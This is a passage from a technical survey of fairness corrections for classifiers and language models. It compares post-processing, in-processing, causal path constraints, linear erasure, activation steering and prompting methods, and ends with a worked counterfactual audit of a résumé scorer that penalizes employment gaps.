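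To deal with the difference in quality, Cruz and Hardt take a model trained for fairness and choose the group pass marks that make it most accurate, with no fairness constraint. They call this "unprocessing" and use it to see how good the model's underlying scores are. They then post-process the model that is most accurate after unprocessing, at every level of slack. On every dataset, this single model matched or beat all the others, within statistical uncertainty. One leading in-processing method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

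This is strong evidence for tables of census data, where standard methods probably produce nearly optimal scores, but weaker evidence for text, which Cruz and Hardt did not test. Fairness training also had some value, since on three of the five main census datasets, the model with the best underlying scores came from a pre-processing or in-processing method.

Lipton and colleagues make a narrower case against training that uses the protected attribute but hides it from the finished model. In their admissions data, an ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of men's rate. Training with sex hidden from the finished model raised this to at most 77.6%. Setting a separate pass mark for each group raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% with less than a 1% loss of accuracy. On a public income dataset, this kind of training left the ratio at 29%, while separate pass marks raised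 it to 52.9% with the same accuracy.

Lipton and colleagues also favour group pass marks because they preserve the order of candidates within each group, so no woman loses her place to a less qualified woman with longer hair. But if the original order reflects an unfair penalty for employment gaps, group pass marks preserve that penalty. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* also objects to hidden-attribute training because, once people respond to the incentives it creates, it may amplify the injustice it was meant to correct.

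These comparisons all measure how much accuracy a method loses to reach a given degree of equality between groups, and none measures what happens to a mediator. A method can therefore do very well on them while leaving the penalty for gaps unchanged.

### Corrections for language-model classifiers

Developers can apply the same ideas when a language model answers a yes-or-no question. In *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), researchers at Google asked the company's 2023 model PaLM 2 whether online comments were toxic. They also trained a small classifier on the model's last-layer activations. Both made more mistakes on comments about some religions than others. The table shows how often they flagged harmless comments about each group, relative to those about Christians.

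| Comments about | Prompted model | Classifier trained on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| Jews | 1.48 | 1.71 |

The researchers tried three instructions asking the model to be fair, one of which named the group concerned. The model still produced about 40% more false flags on harmless comments about Muslims and Jews than on those about Christians.

They then compared two trained corrections:

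in-processing loss = prediction error + λD

post-processing loss = distance from the original predictions + λD

D measures the gap between the scores of harmless comments about different groups, and λ sets how much weight D gets. In-processing trains the small classifier itself, while post-processing trains a separate model whose output shifts the original prediction. Both use the same D, so this is a fairly clean comparison of the two stages.

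Both corrections reduced the disparity without much loss of performance, and correcting during training generally did better on the classifier trained on activations. It could not be used on the prompted model, which involved no training. A correction trained on a small version of PaLM 2 also improved fairness in a larger version, though performance fell more than in the small one. The results cover one dataset and one family of models, which is now long out of date.

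This kind of post-processing uses the comment as well as the score, so it does not need to be given a group label when it makes a decision. It could also, in principle, respond to a mediator. For example, a correction that took résumés as input could learn to add points back for an employment gap, but only if its loss rewarded that. A penalty on differences between groups would not distinguish gaps from the other differences between women's and men's résumés.

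*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) presents a method for models whose weights and activations are secret. For equalized odds, the developer asks the model to predict both the outcome and the person's group, and records the probabilities of the possible answers. The developer then calibrates these probabilities on labelled examples and uses them to train a small fair classifier, without changing the language model. The classifier can use either an in-processing or a post-processing algorithm. With in-processing, the correction happens after the language model's training but during the classifier's.

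Xian and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with GPT-4o and three open models. It gave good combinations of accuracy and fairness throughout, and it worked especially well with little data. On one dataset, it predicted income from four numbers per person, whereas a classifier that used the activations of Llama 3.1 8B took 4,096. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, it beat classifiers trained on the activations or on the original table. With more data, its performance levelled off and both overtook it, presumably because four numbers leave out useful information.

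The method depends on inferring the protected attribute. Leaving out the model's predictions of that attribute usually made the results worse. The exceptions included a dataset of biographies labelled with 28 occupations and a dataset about reoffending. In the biographies, the occupation predictions alone revealed a person's sex with 87.7% accuracy, and adding the model's predictions of sex raised this to 99.6%. In the reoffending dataset, the same approach identified race with only 65.6% accuracy.

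A correction based on such guesses has the same weakness as training with a hidden attribute. It makes little adjustment for a woman whose résumé reads like a typical man's, and it may give some of the adjustment meant for women to a man who took time off to care for his children. Since the small classifier receives only predictions about outcome and group, it also cannot distinguish a low score caused by an employment gap from one caused by weak qualifications.

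### Group labels, legal risk and open-ended text

Standard post-processing needs everyone's group label. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out that the original method assumes these labels are correct. Employers often don't have the labels, and guessing them introduces errors.

Suppose women score eight points lower than men on average, and an employer who guesses sex from résumés misclassifies 10% of each group, independently of their scores. Adding eight points to the score of everyone classified as a woman raises women's average by 7.2 points and men's by 0.8, leaving women 1.6 points behind. A ten-point bonus would equalize the averages, but a tenth of the women would get nothing and a tenth of the men would get ten points.

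Deliberate errors in group labels create a similar problem. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) shows that when labels have been altered to protect privacy, applying the standard correction to them does not guarantee equalized odds for the true groups. It modifies the correction so that the constraint applies to the true groups, whose error rates it estimates from the altered labels.

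In-processing needs labels only for training. It may also look safer legally, since US law restricts adjustments to employment tests such as separate pass marks for women and men. Lipton and colleagues note that hidden-attribute training fits well with *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 against a city that had discarded a promotion exam after seeing the results by race. Such training builds fairness into the design of a test instead of changing the results afterwards. But Lipton and colleagues also argue that a model that can reconstruct sex from other features should be just as legally suspect as one that uses sex directly.

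Both equalized odds and group pass marks also require the model to make countable decisions. A reference letter has no pass mark, and there is no correct letter to measure errors against. A developer could score letters for how strongly they recommend a candidate and steer the model towards equal scores as it writes. The Google researchers note that their post-processing resembles existing methods for steering text in this way. But two letters can get the same score while one praises a candidate's judgment and the other praises her kindness.

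Fine-tuning has an advantage here because it can change the probability of each word without reducing the letter to a score. But the correction still has to carry over to the kind of text people will ask for, and it did not carry over to Llama's bedtime stories.

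## Methods aimed at the mediating route and their costs

Parity training with sex hidden would remove a penalty for lacking a forklift licence as readily as one for an employment gap. An employer who considers only one of these penalties unfair needs a method that acts on a chosen route from sex to the decision. Researchers have tried to build such methods by changing the training objective, the model's activations, the information the model receives or the wording of the prompt. Several of these methods do not remove the penalty for employment gaps.

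### Bounding the effect in training

The most direct approach is to write the path-specific effect into the training problem. Nabi and colleagues choose the model's parameters, θ, to

maximize L(θ) subject to ε₁ ≤ PSE(θ) ≤ ε₂

L is the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits past records. PSE is the estimated effect along the forbidden paths, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the bounds on it. In the running example, the indirect effect through gaps is 0.4β, so a bound of one point in either direction keeps β between −2.5 and 2.5. Parity training constrained only the sum α + 0.4β, so the model could add a bonus for women instead of reducing the penalty for gaps. Bounding the indirect effect separately prevents this.

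The loophole returns if a developer sets a single bound on the combined effect of several forbidden paths. In one simulation, Nabi and colleagues treat the direct path and every path through one mediator as unfair, but require only that the combined effect be near zero. A positive direct effect could then cancel a negative effect through the mediator. A developer who objects to both effects needs to bound each one separately.

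Optimizing under these constraints is hard, so the paper rewrites the model so that the forbidden effect is a single coefficient, which the developer can set to zero. This shortcut works only if the forbidden paths include the direct one. To forbid only the path through gaps, a developer would have to solve the harder constrained optimization problem.

The constrained model also describes a "fair world", the distribution without the forbidden effect that is closest to the records, while the applicants it scores come from the unfair world. To handle this mismatch, Nabi and Shpitser's original method averaged over the features that differ between the two worlds, which discards information about each applicant. In the simulation with a forbidden mediator, that method had a mean squared error of 2.48. A newer version, which also adjusts the distribution of applicants' background characteristics,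 reduced the error to 1.13. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew the causal graph was right.

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, penalize the model's response to a change in the mediator. They first train a generator to estimate what each person's mediators would have been with a different protected attribute. A second network tries to tell the real mediators from the generated ones, and the generator learns to make this as hard as possible. The predictor, h, sees a person's mediators and background characteristics but not the protected attribute. It minimizes:

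prediction error + λ E[(h(X, M) − h(X, M̂))²]

X is the background characteristics, M̂ is the generated mediator, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because one generator might be wrong, Ma and colleagues train ten and use the one that makes the predictor look least fair.

Suppose again that 40% of candidates would have a gap as women but not as men, and that nobody would have one only as a man. The penalty is then λ × 0.4β², which pushes β directly toward zero. Without the penalty, a scorer that learns from the old scores but doesn't see sex would end up with β = −11.67. With squared prediction error, setting λ to 0.5 shrinks β to −6.36, and setting it to 5 shrinks β to −1.25. Each reduction worsens the fit to the old scores.

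Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the generator recovers the right counterfactual and the penalty therefore controls counterfactual fairness. The proof covers only a single continuous mediator, so it does not apply to a yes-or-no employment gap or to a résumé with a dozen mediators that affect one another. Even with a single continuous mediator, the generator may match a woman at the 70th percentile of women's work experience with a man at either the 70th or the 30th percentile of men's, because both matches fit the data equally well.

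They also applied the method to records of criminal defendants. Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, the official risk score wrongly rated 42.0% as high-risk, and the new model 35.2%. The share of reoffenders missed rose from 26.9% to 30.3%. These figures compare the new model with the official score, not with the same model trained without the penalty, so they don't isolate the penalty's effect. No one can check the mediators generated for real people, either. When Ma and colleagues measured fairness on a real income dataset, they used generated mediators for both training and testing, so an error in the generator could affect both.

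Both methods need a causal graph and a table with a column for each mediator, but a résumé provides neither. A developer could use a language model to extract dates and job titles into columns, but the constraint would not cover anything the extraction missed. For instance, if a candidate described a career break as "occasional freelance work", the table might show no gap while the scorer still detected one.

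For text, the nearest equivalent is to write each résumé with and without the gap and penalize the difference in scores, which gives a loss of β². This requires no model of how sex affects gaps, but it teaches the scorer to ignore the gap altogether, including any missing experience that matters for the job.

### Linear erasure and its guarantee

Developers can also try to remove the protected attribute from the model's activations. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard methods. INLP trains a linear classifier to recognize the attribute, projects the activations to remove the direction the classifier used, and repeats with a new classifier. LEACE erases the attribute with a single formula.

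LEACE gives women's and men's activations the same average. A linear model therefore cannot predict sex from the erased activations with lower squared error than it would get by ignoring them, and any linear scorer that uses them gives women and men the same average score. This guarantee is a form of parity, and it does not limit the penalty for a gap.

The running example makes this concrete. Suppose the activations contain only two numbers, A and M, and the scorer reads them with its usual weights, −4 and −10. LEACE makes the smallest change that equalizes the averages. It replaces A with the constant 0.5 and M with M − 0.4A + 0.2, so the score becomes:

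70 − 4(0.5) − 10(M − 0.4A + 0.2) = 66 + 4A − 10M

This is exactly the scorer that parity training produced when it stayed close to the old scores, with the penalty for a gap untouched.

INLP's first classifier relies on stated sex, so the first projection removes A, but women still score four points lower because of their gaps in work history. The second classifier still predicts sex with 70% accuracy from gaps alone, so the second projection removes M too. This eliminates the penalty, along with all the scorer's other information about work history. In a real model, INLP could also remove information about a forklift licence because having one helps predict sex.

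Neither method constrains what later, nonlinear layers do with the activations. After LEACE, the edited mediator is 0.2 or 1.2 for men and −0.2 or 0.8 for women. One more layer could recover every candidate's sex from those four values and restore the old penalty. A similar problem arose with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older systems used to represent words. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg reported that debiasing methods hid the embeddings' systematic gender bias without removing it. Debiasing could make a word such as "nurse" neutral on the line from "he" to "she" and still leave it close to "receptionist".

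Shao and colleagues propose a form of erasure that needs no labels for race or sex. It finds the directions in which the activations for a forum post vary most strongly with the author's self-description, then removes them. They tested it on predicting whether answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were helpful. It often reduced bias by gender, country and reputation at least as much as label-based erasure did.

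This method probably removes more mediators than erasure based on a single label, because people's self-descriptions mention their education and jobs. But it cannot separate the mediators that should affect a decision from those that should not. If a developer used the personal statements on résumés as the self-descriptions, the method could erase applicants' qualifications along with their sex.

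### Editing associations and components

*Fairness Mediator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) targets something narrower, the link from a concept such as violence to a group such as Muslims. Despite its name, the method is unrelated to mediating attributes such as an employment gap. The researchers had ChatGPT list stereotyped concepts and write sentences about them, then cut each sentence off just before it named a group. They ran the sentences through the model and recorded each layer's activations and the probability of each group as the next word. They then trained a small network for each layer to predict those probabilities from the activations. When the model later answers a question, the method repeatedly adjusts the activations in selected layers until the small networks predict nearly equal probabilities for all groups.

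A developer could use the same procedure to stop the model from associating a gap with mothers more than with fathers. That would remove any part of the penalty that comes from inferring a candidate's sex, but not the part that comes from the missing experience.

On the BBQ questions, Fairness Mediator cut LLaMA-2-Chat 7B's average bias score by 84.4% when the text gave enough information to answer and by 80.4% when it didn't. The next best method, fine-tuning on text with swapped identity terms, cut it by about 63% and 42%. INLP made some scores worse. Fairness Mediator also left the model's general knowledge scores unchanged, but on a larger model each answer took about three times as long.

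The method's main failure was over-correction. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the text makes clear that the boy is good at maths, but the corrected model may answer "the girl". A larger concern is that some of the apparent fairness may come from guessing. After the correction, the model answered 37.5% of the age questions and 32.6% of the religion questions correctly. Each question has three options, so random guessing would get about 33% right and have a bias score near zero.

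Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked whether a model can lose its stereotypes about a group and still recognize the group. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. In Gemma-2-9B, they switched off the features that most influenced the model's answers when it matched names to races or genders. Racial bias in its guesses about occupations fell by 34.2%, and its accuracy at recognizing race from names fell by 2.1%. For gender, bias fell by 6.1% and name recognition improved slightly.

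Then they applied the same method to features that influenced the model's answers about education. Gender bias fell by 9.7% and racial bias by 9.4%, but education bias rose by 75.5%. Their measure of bias is:

Σ P(c) log [P(c) / R(c)]

P(c) is the share of the model's answers in category c, and R(c) is the share in a reference distribution. The reference is an even split for race and gender, and the actual distribution in US labour statistics for education. The rise of 75.5% therefore means that the model became less accurate about how much education different occupations require, not that it became prejudiced against people with less education. It named a bachelor's degree too often.

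That would be a serious failure in a résumé scorer, because education is a mediator that employers usually have good reason to consider. When Shan and Mueller instead switched off features active alongside particular demographic labels, education bias fell by 30.7%, but racial bias rose by about 3%. A developer who tested only for race and gender would have preferred the first method and missed the damage.

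An older alternative is to find the components responsible for a bias and fine-tune only those. In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) used three search methods to pick attention heads in a small version of GPT-2. Five heads appeared in all three selections. The researchers then trained only the selected heads on sentences with equal numbers of male and female pronouns.

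Fine-tuning only the best selection of ten attention heads lowered the model's preference for stereotyped sentences on CrowS-Pairs from 58% to 55%, while fine-tuning the whole model did not lower it. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by 17.5%, compared with 44.2% for the whole model. But on WinoBias, a test of which worker a pronoun refers to, fine-tuning the ten heads made no significant difference, and fine-tuning the whole model worked better. The researchers had located the heads with prompts like "The nurse said that", and heads that matter in those prompts may matter less elsewhere. To find the heads behind a mediated penalty, a developer would have to search with résumés that differ in the mediator.

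A more recent method steers activations while the model runs. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, tested it on TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables and is not a language model. The tasks were to predict urinary infections in young children and reoffending by defendants. The researchers made pairs of records in two ways. In one, they changed only the person's race. In the other, a language model also changed any features that it judged race to affect, and the researchers discarded the 23% to 32% of records that broke causal relationships estimated from the data. The steering vector is the difference between a layer's activations for the two records in a pair:

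v = a(x) − a(x′)

Adding a multiple of this vector reduced the total effect of race in seven of eight combinations of vector and dataset. In three cases, the vectors from race-only pairs reduced it by 0.089 to 0.154 on a probability scale and lowered accuracy by up to 5.5 percentage points. In the fourth, they raised the effect by 0.165. The vectors from the fuller edits reduced the effect less, by 0.018 to 0.088, and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

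Anderson and colleagues report that most of the reduction was in the direct effect, and they conclude that steering did less about effects mediated by features correlated with race. Their formulas don't support that conclusion, because they define the indirect effect as the part that passes through layer 10 of the network and don't use a patient's or defendant's other features to separate the two effects. The result is therefore evidence about an internal mediator, and doesn't show whether steering would reduce a penalty for something like an employment gap.

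### Withholding the attribute

The simplest way to stop a model from using race or sex is not to mention it. But the information is often already in the conversation, and a user can only ask the model to disregard it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tests whether models can do this. Christian and Mazor adapted 65 yes-or-no decisions, on matters such as loans and promotions, from an existing dataset. They presented each one for men and women of four races, along with a blind version that left out race and used "they". The table gives the average distance between a model's answer and its answer to the blind version, in log odds of "yes".

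| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy of the text | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 is enough to turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 79%, and every instruction increased the distance. Yet the instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups. This can happen when an instruction makes a model more likely to say "yes" to everyone, which narrows the gap between groups but moves all the answers away from the blind ones. An instruction can also reverse a bias. GPT-4.1 initially favoured men in a scholarship decision, but favoured women when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's sex.

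Christian and Mazor then let the models consult a copy of themselves that had seen only the blind version. The models almost always adopted the copy's answer. Their decisions were closer to the blind ones than with no instruction, and no significant group bias remained. The researchers supplied the redacted text for this test because the models were unreliable at blinding their own copies. The models often didn't consult a copy, and Qwen left gendered pronouns in most of the requests it wrote. An employer could avoid this problem by showing the model only redacted résumés.

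Even perfect blinding leaves the penalty for a gap in place, because the blind copy's input still includes the gap. If the résumé scorer treats a candidate of unstated sex as halfway between a woman and a man, its blind score is 68 − 10M. This is the same score the employer got by averaging two scores for each résumé, and women still average four points less than men. The blind copy may also infer a candidate's sex from a mention of a women's college or maternity leave. The experiment could not reveal this problem, because the scenarios were otherwise identical for every group.

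An employer can also withhold the mediator. In a field experiment by Kristal and colleagues, résumés did better when they omitted dates, hiding when a candidate was out of work, but still showed the amount of experience. Few mediators are so easy to separate from the useful information they carry. The employers in that experiment were also human, and a language model might treat missing dates as suspicious.

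### Prompting for relevant facts

Most prompts against bias tell a model what to ignore, but Li and colleagues also use prompts that tell it what to rely on. Their framework starts from a causal account of the training text: people write about male chief executives and female secretaries more often than about the reverse. A model that has learned such associations can use them as shortcuts. For example, if a sentence mentions a teacher and a driver and then uses "she", the model may take the pronoun to refer to the teacher because it associates teaching with women.

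The remedy is to first ask the model which of the two situations is more likely in real life, without mentioning gender. The model then uses its answer to interpret the original sentence. Li and colleagues combine this with prompts that discourage biased reasoning, and report that their strategies significantly outperform earlier prompting methods. The approach needs no access to a model's weights or activations, so it works with commercial models.

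A similar prompt could address the penalty for an employment gap. Before showing the model any candidates, the employer could ask what the job requires and whether a year away from work affects a person's ability to do it. If the model answers that a year away makes no difference to a forklift driver's work, applying that answer to every candidate should reduce the penalty for women and men alike. None of the other methods makes the model give a reason for the penalty.

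The model might instead give an employment gap heavy weight. Li and colleagues classify text as "social-agnostic" if it doesn't explicitly contain information about a social category, and an employment gap meets that description. Prompting the model to rely on such facts could therefore preserve or even increase the penalty. But they define an unbiased decision as one that is statistically independent of the protected attribute. When women have more gaps than men, a model can follow the prompt and still fail to meet that definition.

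The framework also assumes that a well-trained and well-aligned model will take the prompt properly into account. The blinding experiment gives reason to doubt this, since both models failed to disregard information when asked. Relying on a stated fact may be easier than disregarding one, but a developer should test this by editing the candidates' résumés rather than by reading the model's explanations.

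### A worked audit of the résumé scorer

Suppose an employer used attribute-swap training on the scorer that deducted five extra points when a woman had a gap. All the training pairs showed unbroken careers, so the training didn't remove the extra deduction. The scorer now computes the score as 70 − 10M − 5AM, but the auditor doesn't know this.

The auditor takes 400 résumés submitted for the job and writes four versions of each, varying whether the applicant is a woman or a man and whether the résumé has a gap. The table shows what the auditor would find, next to the results for the scorer that LEACE produced.

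| Change to the résumé | Swap-trained scorer | Scorer after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Man to woman, no gap | 0 | +4 |
| Man to woman, with a gap | −5 | +4 |
| Gap added, man | −10 | −10 |
| Gap added, woman | −15 | −10 |
| Both changed, at actual gap rates | −7 | 0 |

This test varies sex and holds the career gap fixed. From the zero in the first row, the auditor can conclude that the scorer does not respond, on average, to this signal of sex when a career is unbroken. The precision of that conclusion depends on the sample. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of five points, 400 pairs give the average to within about half a point. The auditor should also check the individual differences, because large ones in opposite directions can average to zero, and should repeat the test with another signal of sex, such as pronouns instead of names.

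The −5 in the second row is a direct effect of stated sex, because nothing else in the text differs. The employer can correct it by adding résumés with gaps to the swap training. If both rows had been zero, the auditor could have ruled out a direct effect but could not have concluded that women and men would do equally well in practice.

**Varying the gap while holding sex fixed** shows that the scorer deducts ten points from men with a gap and fifteen from women. The auditor also needs to know how common gaps are in each group to calculate how much the penalty contributes to the difference between the groups. Women have gaps 40 percentage points more often, so the contribution is −4 points at the men's penalty or −6 at the women's.

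This test shows that there is a penalty but not the reason for it. The auditor can create a gap by deleting a job, which also removes experience, or by moving the earlier jobs back in time, which keeps total experience the same. If deleting a job lowers a man's score by ten points and moving the dates lowers it by three, about seven points are for the lost experience and three are for the gap itself. The auditor can then vary the explanation for the gap. If two years of childcare reduce the score more than two years of illness, the scorer is responding to something besides time away from work, and the employer would have trouble justifying that part of the penalty, though whether the rest is fair depends on the job.

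For the last row, the auditor varies both sex and gaps, giving 60% of the women's résumés and 20% of the men's a gap, as in the applicant pool. Women average 61 and men 68, a difference of −7. This supports a claim about how the scorer treats the two groups' typical résumés with respect to sex and gaps, whatever caused the gaps. Comparing only a woman with a gap to a man without one would give −15, which exaggerates the average difference.

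An auditor cannot tell from the −7 alone which route is responsible. If the auditor changes stated sex first, while the résumés still have men's gap rates, −1 comes from stated sex and −6 from gaps. If the auditor changes the gap rates first, −4 comes from gaps and −3 from stated sex. An auditor should report both splits. A zero would be no easier to interpret, as the results for the scorer after LEACE show.

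Finally, the auditor can compare the result with the scores of real applicants. If the women who applied scored nine points lower on average than the men, about two points would come from something the audit did not vary, such as seniority or age. The auditor would have to edit those features next.
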